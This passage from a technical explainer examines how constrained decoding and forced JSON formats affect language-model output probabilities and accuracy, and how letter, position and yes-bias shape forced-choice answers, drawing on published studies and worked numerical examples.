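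Ferguson and colleagues show that well-formed output can still have the wrong content. On tables of sports results, with the schema in the prompt, 90% of the outputs were well-formed, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. The scoring was strict, since a field could hold a whole nested list of athletes and fail because of its structure even if most of the values were right. Across all the well-formed outputs in the benchmark, 72.9% of fields passed.

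### How masking can reverse the odds

Suppose a schema allows two values for the status of a valve, "not tested" and "held pressure", because the developer forgot to add one for valves that failed. For valve 12, the model gives "not" a probability of 0.8 as the first token and "held" 0.2. After "not", "tested" has a probability of only 0.1, because the model would usually continue with "holding pressure". After "held", "pressure" has a probability of 0.9.

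| Output | Probability without a constraint | Probability with masking | Share of well-formed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| not tested | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.08/0.26 = 31% |
| held pressure | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18/0.26 = 69% |
| Anything else | 0.74 | 0 | – |

Both first tokens can lead to a well-formed answer, so the mask removes neither, and the software picks "not" 80% of the time. The mask then allows only "tested", raising its probability from 0.1 to 1, so 80% of replies are "not tested". If the developer instead let the model write freely and threw away every malformed reply, only 31% of the remaining replies would be "not tested". If the software always picked the most probable token the mask allows, it would print "not tested" every time, although the model gives "held pressure" more than twice the probability.

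Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the masked probability of a whole answer $w$ as

$$P_{\text{mask}}(w)=\frac{P(w)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Masking distorts the probabilities because it divides them by different numbers, 0.1 for "not tested" and 0.9 for "held pressure". Discarding malformed replies divides both by 0.26.

Nguyen and colleagues use the same equation to show that, because no $Z_t$ exceeds 1, masking never makes the right answer less probable if that answer fits the schema and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. Their proof compares masking with a single unconstrained reply and counts malformed replies as wrong. In the example, masking does make both answers more probable. If "held pressure" is right, masking returns it 20% of the time, compared with 18% for a single unconstrained reply. But a developer who retries until a reply is well-formed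 gets it 69% of the time. A later section covers accuracy in practice.

Masking can also hide the problem from anyone who looks at token probabilities. An interface that reports probabilities after masking gives 0.8 for the first token of "not tested" and 1 for the second, without showing that the model originally gave the whole phrase a probability of 0.08. Developers who run their own models can store $Z_t$ at each step, and a very low value shows where the schema ruled out the tokens the model favoured.

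### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, set out to remove this distortion. Their target is the model's own distribution, restricted to well-formed outputs and rescaled once over whole outputs. To sample from it one token at a time, the software has to weight each token by $c$, the probability that the model, writing freely from there, would end up with a well-formed output:

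$$Q(w_t\mid w_{<t})=\frac{P(w_t\mid w_{<t})\,c(w_{\le t})}{\sum_{v}P(v\mid w_{<t})\,c(w_{<t},v)}$$

They call $c$ the expected future grammaticality. In the valve example, $c$ is 0.1 after "not" and 0.9 after "held", and these values give the 31% in the table. Ordinary masking in effect sets $c$ to 1 for every token that could lead to a well-formed ending, however unlikely that ending is.

In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a string of binary digits that ends in 1. Mixtral, an open model, did this about 90% of the time without a constraint. When masking restricted it to a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit binary string that starts with 1, only 30% of its strings ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and from there it could only write 00000.

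Computing $c$ exactly is usually impractical, because it depends on everything the model might write next. Park and colleagues propose an algorithm, ASAp, that learns $c$ from repeated samples. The first draw uses ordinary masking, so a developer who makes only one call gets no benefit. That draw gives "not tested" with a probability of 80%. If it does, it also reveals that "tested" had a probability of only 0.1, so the software lowers $c$ after "not" from 1 to 0.1. On the second draw, "not" has a weight of 0.08 and "held" still has 0.2, which gives "not tested" a probability of 29%. Once the software has also drawn "held pressure" and lowered its $c$ to 0.9, the probability of "not tested" settles at 31%.

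Rejection sampling is a simpler solution for short answers. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes this method, which draws freely from the model and discards any output that breaks the format. In the valve example, it takes about four attempts on average and gives exactly the right distribution. For a long record with a strict schema, it might almost never produce a valid output.

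Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the distortion for Qwen3-8B on small JSON formats that allowed between 3 and 24 different outputs. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs, ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. It is 0.49 in the valve example, so an error of that size is plausible, at least for a small model. They also proved that a common way of speeding up generation, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, does not remove the distortion.

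When a schema allows only a limited number of outputs, software can calculate $c$ exactly. Nie and colleagues did this for formats with up to 2,000 outputs, which removed the distortion. They also prove that the calculation is intractable in the worst case for grammars in general. An approximation that looked only one token ahead made the distortion worse on some JSON formats.

Later methods try to get closer to the model's own distribution with fewer samples. *AdapTrack* (2025) reports getting closer than either plain masking or ASAp on four datasets. On two of them, ASAp did about as well as plain masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to fit the grammar instead of correcting the sampling. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved results by an average of 9.8 points over masking and choosing the most probable allowed token at each step. But training also changes the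 model's probabilities, so a developer would have to recheck their calibration.

### Why one-token answers escape the distortion

Nie and colleagues show that masking is exact only when every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a well-formed ending. A one-token answer meets this condition if the software stops after that token, because no later token can break the format. Masking then gives the same result as rescaling the first-token probabilities in the previous section, where 0.36 for "yes" and 0.18 for "no" became 67% for "yes". For a developer who only needs a yes/no probability, masking therefore has no advantage over rescaling, and it loses the answer mass unless the software stores it.

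The result changes if the reply has to end after the answer. Suppose the model would stop after "yes" 90% of the time but after "no" only 30% of the time, because it tends to explain a "no". The complete reply "yes" then has a probability of 0.324 and the complete reply "no" 0.054, so grammar-aligned decoding would return "yes" 86% of the time. Masking still gives 67%, which better reflects the model's judgement here, because a "no" followed by an explanation is still a "no". Grammar-aligned decoding recovers the model's distribution over texts, which can differ from its distribution over answers.

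Spelling can cause a similar problem. A careful readout adds the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes", but a schema that lists only the lower-case forms masks "Yes". If the 0.36 consists of 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.06 for "yes", and all of the 0.18 is on "no", masking changes the result from 0.36/0.54, or 67% "yes", to 0.06/0.24, or 25%, which flips the answer to "no". Stating the exact spelling in the prompt should move most of the probability to the listed forms, and the answer mass will show whether it has.

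### Options that take several tokens

Options on a list often take more than one token, and some share their first token, as "not tested" and "not applicable" do, so the first token's probability can't separate them. If the interface gives token probabilities before masking, the developer can multiply the probabilities of each option's tokens, then divide the result by the total for all the options. This is the exact correction for a short list. The developer can also explain the options in the prompt and have the model return a one-token code such as "A" or "B", although models may be biased towards some letters.

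### Where the guarantee stops

Every major provider supports only part of the JSON Schema language. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 listed values, and returns an error if a schema uses an unsupported feature. It can enforce a minimum and maximum for a number, except with fine-tuned models, where the schema can't keep a `confidence` field between 0 and 1. Databricks' *Structured outputs* rules out text patterns and `anyOf`, which lets a field take one of several forms. Google Cloud's *Structured output* says that the schema counts towards the input token limit.

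These limits can outweigh the benefit of the constraint. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their 210 attempts with the providers' structured modes, the number of well-formed outputs fell from 107 to 77. Most of the drop came from one résumé schema, which had produced 26 well-formed outputs with prompting. In structured mode, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected the schema before generating any output. Providers may have relaxed their limits since then, which a developer can check by submitting the schema before building on it.

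Even an accepted schema doesn't guarantee a complete object. The mask blocks tokens that break the format, but the model can still reach the token limit before it finishes, leaving invalid JSON. In OpenAI's JSON mode, if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write spaces and line breaks until it runs out of tokens, because JSON permits them. OpenAI's models can also refuse a request for safety reasons, and the API returns the refusal in a separate field. A program therefore has to check why the model stopped and whether it refused before reading the answer.

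The guarantee also depends on the masking software. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* reports that several published implementations mask tokens that the grammar allows. The output still fits the schema, so such a bug is hard to notice, but it may prevent the model from writing the right answer.

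## Does forcing the format make the answer less accurate?

Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking can't make a well-formed right answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same. In practice they rarely do, because a developer who forces a format usually rewrites the prompt too, and the model then often writes less reasoning, or none. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether structured output lowers accuracy, largely because many of their comparisons changed other things besides the constraint.

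### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. It compared free text with JSON requested in the prompt and, for three of the models, with JSON mode. Each JSON reply had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and on Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. For example, "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN".

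| Model | GSM8K, free text (%) | GSM8K, JSON requested (%) | GSM8K, JSON mode (%) | Last Letter, free text (%) | Last Letter, JSON requested (%) | Last Letter, JSON mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

JSON mode brought all three models' accuracy on Last Letter close to zero. JSON itself can't be the whole reason, because Gemini did better when the prompt asked for JSON than it did in free text. Tam and colleagues found that every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the answer couldn't draw on the reasoning. This order probably explains much of the drop, but the size of its effect is uncertain because they didn't test the same schema with the two fields swapped.

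Malformed replies explain another part of the drop in accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on GSM8K in free text but 23.4% when asked for JSON, and 60% of its JSON replies failed to parse. Llama 3 8B lost 26 points, and 23% of its replies failed to parse. JSON mode raised its score again, possibly because it prevents such errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors, so its answers themselves got worse.

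In classification, by contrast, Gemini's accuracy rose from 41.6% in free text to 84.9% in JSON mode when it had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevents mistakes in selecting one. They also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's schema-based constrained decoding. Compared with free text, its score fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K but rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on Last Letter.

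*Say What You Mean* (November 2024) is a reply to Tam and colleagues by Kurt, writing for .txt, which makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines and so has a commercial interest in the answer. His main objection, that the prompts were not equivalent, is easy to check. The free-text prompt described the reply format, but the JSON-mode prompt he found for Llama 3 8B read "You must use the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. He also criticised Tam and colleagues for using a second model to pick the answer out of each reply. On one set of recorded free-text replies, this method gave an accuracy of 57%, while a strict search pattern gave 35% and a more flexible one gave 61%.

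Kurt then reran Last Letter on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that described the JSON fields and included a worked example. Accuracy was 73% without a constraint and 77% with one. The test has 150 questions, so the difference is six questions and could be due to chance. His schema also required the answer to be four capital letters, which narrowed the possible answers as well as setting the format. The rerun shows that Llama 3 8B can do the task well in JSON, although Tam and colleagues had measured 8% accuracy. But it covers only one model and doesn't establish how much a format lowers accuracy when the prompt is good.

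### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of the prompt from that of the mask. They gave six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, questions in competition maths, graduate science and logic. Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same prompt and a mask. The formats left room for reasoning before the answer. When a reply was malformed, the researchers still tried to extract its answer, so a format error didn't automatically count as a wrong answer.

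Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the mask was added. The request lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The mask lowered it by less than 2 more, but raised the share of well-formed replies from 56% to 92%. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the effect appeared without the mask.

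Lee and colleagues also tested four commercial models. GPT-5 nano, the oldest, lost 5.2 points on average when asked for a format, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5. They can't tell whether training on structured output or something else explains the difference. Still, a format request evidently doesn't have to lower accuracy, and current leading models may well lose little or no accuracy when given a simple schema.

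Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about where the cost lies. He ran three open models on 200 GSM8K problems with five random seeds:

| Model | Free text (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) | Cost of enforcement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 | 25.3 |

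Verma treats the gpt-oss result as secondary because it was noisier. So the conclusion that enforcement itself lowers accuracy depends mainly on Llama, since Qwen lost only 1.2 points and still did better with enforced JSON than in free text.

Part of the disagreement arises because an average can hardly move even when a mask does a lot of harm to one model. In the results of Lee and colleagues, for example, enforcing JSON lowered SmolLM3-3B's score on competition maths by a further 11 points. A second explanation is that a mask can stop a model from reasoning before it answers. A model that is merely asked for JSON may work through the problem in ordinary text and add the object at the end, as Nguyen and colleagues observed. A mask that requires the object to start at once rules this out. If the schema has no good place for reasoning, the model has to answer without it, and the resulting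 loss of accuracy will appear as an effect of enforcement in a comparison of requested and enforced JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K. They asked for a reasoning field followed by an answer field, and ran the same prompt with and without the constraint. Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to Verma's model, scored 42.1% without the constraint and 71.8% with it. Only 58.7% of the unconstrained replies parsed, and Nguyen and colleagues counted the rest as wrong, even when the only fault was code-block markers around the object. Dividing 42.1 by 58.7 gives 72% accuracy among the replies that parsed, almost the same as with the constraint. So the constraint seems to have made more replies usable without making the model better or worse at maths.

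A constraint can also improve an answer when the schema contains information about that answer. Nguyen and colleagues compared a schema that accepts any text as the answer with one that accepts exactly four letters. On the Last Letter task, Llama 3 8B reasoned freely before answering. It scored 53.6% with no constraint, 53.6% with the any-text schema and 71.0% with the four-letter schema. In one reply, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the four-letter schema changed this to "oyaa". Other gains came only from removing spaces between the letters, and a more lenient scorer would have accepted those answers with the spaces.

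### Wrong answers in well-formed output

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models small enough to run on a user's own device, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 artificial problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. In one setting the prompt asked for JSON, and in another the software enforced a schema with only an answer field.

| Share of replies (%) | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
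|---|---|---|
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Well-formed | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Well-formed and right | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Well-formed but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |

A program that accepts only well-formed replies would get nearly the same number of right answers whether the JSON was requested or the schema was enforced. With requested JSON, it would reject 38.5% of replies, which the developer could retry or send to a larger model, and about 20% of the replies it accepted would be right. With the schema enforced, it would accept every reply, but only 11% would be right. The mask therefore removes a warning sign, because malformed output often means the model can't do the task.

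On the arithmetic problems, when JSON was requested but not enforced, 32.2% of replies contained the right answer, but only 3.3% were both right and well-formed. Enforcing the schema raised the latter figure to 5.3%. Without enforcement, the models may have worked through the steps in a form the schema doesn't allow, although Ray's comparison doesn't prove this. Across the five tasks, enforcing the schema lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy by 20 points but raised SmolLM2 1.7B's.

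In a more realistic test, Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar function calls. It got 91.5% right with requested JSON but only 48.0% with the enforced schema, although every call was well-formed in both settings. The duration was the only error in 102 of the 104 enforced-schema failures. For example, the model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, which a calendar would accept as valid.

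Masking alone doesn't easily explain this result. If nearly every reply already fits the schema, a mask that blocks only schema-breaking tokens has almost nothing to block, and accuracy should barely change. The mask may have been stricter than the check afterwards, for example because it fixed the spacing or the order of the fields, or the two prompts may have differed in a way that mattered. The 43.5-point loss came from one particular combination of model, prompt and software, so we shouldn't expect every schema to reduce accuracy that much.

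### Large schemas

With large schemas, models often fail to return a complete reply at all. The PDF tests by Ferguson and colleagues, described in the previous section, included company filings with a schema of 369 fields. A complete record takes about 24,400 tokens. None of the six models produced a well-formed record, whether the schema was in the prompt or the provider enforced it.

Enforcement had mixed effects on smaller schemas. On research papers, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 6% of fields with a prompt alone to 51% in structured mode, and GPT-5's rose from 0% to 32%. Many of the GPT models' failures with the prompt alone were empty replies, so structured mode probably helped mainly by getting them to return something. On loan agreements, however, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 87% to 70%.

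The parser, not the model, keeps track of the grammar, so Ferguson and colleagues' suggestion that this task may compete with the model's attention to the document seems unlikely. The drop on loan agreements is 22 fields across ten documents. An unusable record scores zero on every field, so two failed records would be enough to cause the drop. Structured mode also moved the schema from the prompt to a separate setting, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

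### Short replies, unfamiliar formats and truncation

Asking for a format tends to shorten the reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens. When a model answered a question correctly in free text, it got the same question wrong in a structured format about a quarter of the time, with or without the mask. This error rate was lowest when the two replies had similar lengths and exceeded 40% when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer.

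Since average accuracy fell by only about 4 points, many other questions must have changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably happen even if a model answered the same prompt twice. The link with length doesn't prove that shorter reasoning causes the errors, because the difficulty of a question may affect both reasoning length and accuracy. The stronger evidence is that the loss mostly disappears when a model can reason before formatting its answer, as the next part describes.

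Forcing a model to use an unfamiliar format can also make its answers less accurate. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer competition maths questions in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points. It fell by only 3 points when they requested XML without enforcing it, and rose by 2 when they enforced JSON. When forced to use XML, the model often wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and enforcement, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

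The same problem can affect a one-word choice if the allowed words don't match the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked four small Qwen models whether film reviews were "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When they kept the same prompt but allowed only other words, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. A developer can avoid this loss by using the same labels in the prompt and the schema.

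Truncation can look like a loss of ability when the model ran out of tokens. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the GSM8K test in free text with different limits on the length of the reply. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59% of replies hit the limit and accuracy was 52%. With 512 tokens, 3% hit it and accuracy was 92%. In Verma's first comparison of formats, the model's thinking mode was left on for free text, so long chains of reasoning used up the limit before the model reached an answer. Free-text accuracy was 27%, and switching off thinking raised it to 91%. Unless a study reports how many replies hit the limit in each format, readers can't rule out truncation as the cause of a difference in accuracy.

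### Reasoning before formatting

The remedy that needs no extra call is to put a reasoning field before the answer field, as in the self-check from the second section. But the order of the fields isn't enough on its own. With a reasoning field first, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on Last Letter in Kurt's test and 2% in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Kurt's prompt contained a worked example that named each last letter in turn, whereas the other prompt only told the model to think step by step inside the field. The example probably accounts for much of the difference, although the prompts also differed in other details.

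A second method uses two calls. The model first answers in free text, with no format mentioned, and the second call converts the answer into JSON. Tam and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same accuracy as free text for most models, although the conversion occasionally introduced errors. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, two calls significantly improved accuracy over a single structured reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Removing the harm done by the format can't explain all of this gain, because Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3.1 32B scored 7 to 8 points higher on the science questions with two calls than in free text. The second call may have corrected some answers, or made them easier for the scorer to find. The method roughly doubles the number of tokens.

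Models with a thinking mode can separate the two steps within one call by reasoning in hidden text before they write the structured reply. This raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average, more than the two-call method did, but significantly reduced it in 11 of the 72 comparisons, mostly on logic puzzles. When Lee and colleagues asked for essays and similar texts in LaTeX, a judge model rated them lower than free text, even after the researchers removed the markup. Thinking first didn't help with these texts and sometimes widened the gap.

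The third method switches on the mask only for the final answer. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the model writes freely until it produces the token that normally ends a reply. The software then applies the grammar, and the model writes a short JSON object containing only the answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens per reply. The table compares the three methods on Last Letter, all with the four-letter rule.

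| Model | Reasoning field inside JSON (%) | Free reasoning, then a second call (%) | Free reasoning, then a switch to the grammar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3 | – | 95.7 |

Free reasoning helped Llama 3 8B a great deal and the newer Qwen3.5 models a little, while Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON. The benefit can grow with the length of the task. When the researchers doubled the number of names to eight, Qwen3.5-9B scored 62.7% inside JSON and 70.5% with the switch.

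Ray recommends the same approach, "reason free, constrain late", but the calendar test offers little support for it. In the test's "delayed packaging", the model had already written its calls in JSON, as requested, and software then rewrote them in a standard form. This step automatically kept the 91.5% accuracy, so it didn't test whether free reasoning helps.

Each of these methods also changes the probabilities in the answer field, so a developer who adds reasoning to improve accuracy has to recalibrate those probabilities.

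## Does a forced choice show a judgement or the way the question was put?

A model that reasons before it fills in a schema keeps most of its accuracy, but its final choice can still depend on how the developer put the question. Some models favour the option labelled A, and some answer "yes" too readily. Sometimes the best answer, such as "I don't know" or "both", isn't on the list, so the model has to pick another. Swapping the options can cancel a preference for A, but it doesn't help when the best answer is missing.

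### Preferences for a letter or a position

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave multiple-choice questions to 20 models and then moved every right answer to the same letter. A model with no preference among the letters would score about the same whichever letter was correct. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, the four-option benchmark from the second section.

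| Model | Original order (%) | Right answer at A (%) | At B (%) | At C (%) | At D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama 30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo when the answer options were in their original order, but 3 points above it when every right answer was moved to A. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern of letter preference within model families, though each model tended to favour the same letters across different subjects.

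A model that often picks A may favour that letter or whichever option comes first. To separate the two, researchers measured how often a model chose the right answer when it was labelled with each letter, and took the standard deviation of these rates. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, lowered it only to 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option lowered it to 1.0, so this model's bias came mainly from the letters. Without the letters, some other models still strongly preferred certain positions, and the bias of Llama 2 13B and 70B rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

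Removing the letters is generally a poor remedy, because it lowered accuracy for most models. Without letters, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole option texts, which seems to be a worse way of asking. Simple prompts didn't help much either. The deviation was 6.1 when they told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order, and 4.5 when they let it reason first.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones. Zheng and colleagues also read the open models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters. Wang and colleagues later found that reordering the options changed written answers less than it changed answers read from the first token.

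### Swapping the options and correcting for the preference

Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a letter depends only on the model's prior preference for that letter and its belief in the option the letter stands for.

$$P(\text{letter})\propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter})\times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{option})$$

Suppose a model has a prior preference of 70% for A and 30% for B, and believes with 60% probability that a report supports a claim. When A stands for "supported", A gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and B gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. When A stands for "unsupported", A gets 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and B gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Rescaling each pair to sum to 1 gives the probabilities in the table.

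| Order | A | B | "Supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = supported, B = unsupported | 78% | 22% | 78% |
| A = unsupported, B = supported | 61% | 39% | 39% |

The model picks A both times, so it contradicts itself. The simplest remedy is to average the probability of "supported" over the two orders, which gives 58%. If the assumption holds, the average always falls on the correct side of 50%, but it understates the model's confidence. If the model had the same belief but a 95% preference for A, the average would be only 52%.

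Prior correction recovers the 60% itself. The odds of A are 3.5 to 1 in the first order and 1.56 to 1 in the second. The model's belief raises the odds in one order by the same factor as it lowers them in the other, so multiplying the two odds cancels it. The square root of the product is 2.33, which corresponds to the 70% preference for A. Dividing 3.5 by 2.33 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, but four orders are enough to put each option under each letter once. Prior correction needs even fewer calls. In PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, the developer estimates the model's preference for each letter by reordering the options on about 5% of the questions, then uses that estimate to correct the answers to the rest, which need only one call each. This doesn't require an answer key. The method assumes that the preference is the same for every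 question, but it might well be stronger on questions the model can't answer.

Whichever method developers use, they should keep the results from both orders, because the average alone can't distinguish the model in the table from one that gives 58% in each order. If an interface returns only letters, the model in the example would choose A both times, which means it picked a different option in each order. A program can then treat the question as undecided.

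### The lean towards "yes"

A yes/no question has no options to reorder, and a model may be biased towards the word "yes" just as it may be towards the letter A. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a study in which Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three versions of GPT-3 directly whether sentences were grammatical. The models did better than chance, but their accuracy was low, their answers changed when the question was repeated, and they leaned towards "yes". They also did better on grammatical sentences than on ungrammatical ones, as a bias towards "yes" would produce.

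In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied by comparing the probabilities that models give to pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. The strength of a model's preference within a pair matched human judgements.

The two results are compatible. A model that accepts 90% of grammatical sentences and 60% of ungrammatical ones scores 65% on a test with equal numbers of each. Under the standard model of noisy evidence from the first section, a model with equally good evidence and no lean towards either answer would score about 70%. If it were given one sentence of each kind and had to pick the grammatical one, it would score about 77%, because it could compare two pieces of evidence instead of judging one. Scores on yes/no questions and scores on pairs therefore shouldn't be compared directly,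 because they don't measure knowledge of grammar on the same scale.

The answer key can also be wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) rechecked seven sentences from a later paper by Dentella and colleagues, which had stipulated the right answers without asking people. Human judgements agreed with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on five of the seven sentences and differed from the stipulated answers on six.

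### Forced choice against yes/no questions in current models

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) compares all three methods on 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. It tests whether the models understand emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits as a reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" doesn't. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

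For sentence probabilities, a model got a pair right if it gave the fitting sentence the higher probability. For forced choice, it saw both sentences as A and B, once in each order. It got the pair right if the odds of "A" against "B" were higher when A was the fitting sentence:

$$\frac{P(\text{A}\mid C_1)}{P(\text{B}\mid C_1)}>\frac{P(\text{A}\mid C_2)}{P(\text{B}\mid C_2)}$$

Here $C_1$ is the prompt that labels the fitting sentence A, and $C_2$ is the prompt that labels it B. A constant preference for A multiplies both sides by the same factor, so it cancels.

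Sentence probabilities beat chance in every model and beat both kinds of question in the small models. Forced choice improved with model size, and in the larger Gemma 4 models it beat sentence probabilities by a wide margin. The best score, 95.3%, came from forced choice with Gemma 4 31B. The prompt wording mattered, since in two of these three Gemma models only one of the two forced-choice prompts gave this advantage. Outside the Gemma family, forced choice had a significant advantage only in Qwen3.5 27B, with one prompt and by a smaller margin.

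Yes/no questions generally did worse than forced choice, especially in the larger models. Pasternak counted a pair as right if "yes" was more likely, relative to "no", for the fitting sentence than for the other, so a constant lean towards "yes" cancels out here too and can't explain the gap. The statistical advantage of pairs in the grammar example can't explain it either, because this score already compares the two sentences. He suggests that seeing both sentences shows the model what to judge, whereas "acceptable" is ambiguous when a single sentence is grammatical but has its emphasis in the wrong place. But he notes that a better yes/no prompt might narrow the gap.

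Forced choice may beat sentence probabilities because it puts the emphasis marks in the prompt. Models rarely write these marks unprompted, so a sentence's probability depends partly on how unusual the marks are. Pasternak checked this explanation by replacing bold and capitals with random strings of punctuation. Accuracy fell with every method, to about chance for yes/no answers, but it fell less for forced choice than for sentence probabilities. Forced choice was now significantly better than sentence probabilities in 12 of 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5.

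A paired choice with the order swapped may be the best way to find out what a strong model can tell apart. But it shows only which of two sentences is better, and a developer who has to decide whether a single document supports a claim may have no natural second option to offer.

### When "no" means "correct"

The word that stands for "correct" also matters. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and then judge their own answers. Some prompts used "Yes" to mean the answer was correct, as usual, and others used "No". The main results cover four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all from before 2025.

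Jang and colleagues also examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. They fitted a probe, a linear formula that uses the final hidden state before the verdict to predict whether the answer is correct. They fitted it on ordinary yes/no prompts and applied it unchanged to the reversed ones. For a second version, they compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions, found the few directions in which these states regularly differed, and removed those directions from the probe. The table gives the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

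| Instruction | Model's own verdict | Probe | Probe without the instruction's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |

The models could still distinguish many right answers from wrong ones, but their verdicts no longer reflected this. Asking whether the answer was incorrect had a similar effect. Changing the symbols without reversing their usual meaning, for example from "Yes" and "No" to "A" and "B", hardly affected the probe. Halfway through the layers, the original probe had an AUROC of about 0.78 under both ordinary and reversed instructions. In layers near the end, its AUROC was 0.81 under ordinary instructions but 0.65 when "No" meant correct.

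Jang and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its judgement but fails to express it. They found that verdicts got worse mainly where the model didn't apply the reversed meanings, so part of the explanation may be that it failed to follow an instruction, for example by still saying "Yes" for correct answers. The probe also shows only that the hidden state contains the information, and its score of 0.78 to 0.81 is far from perfect. For developers, the result favours prompts in which "yes" keeps its usual meaning. A schema with a field such as `is_invalid`, where `false` is the good outcome, risks the same confusion.

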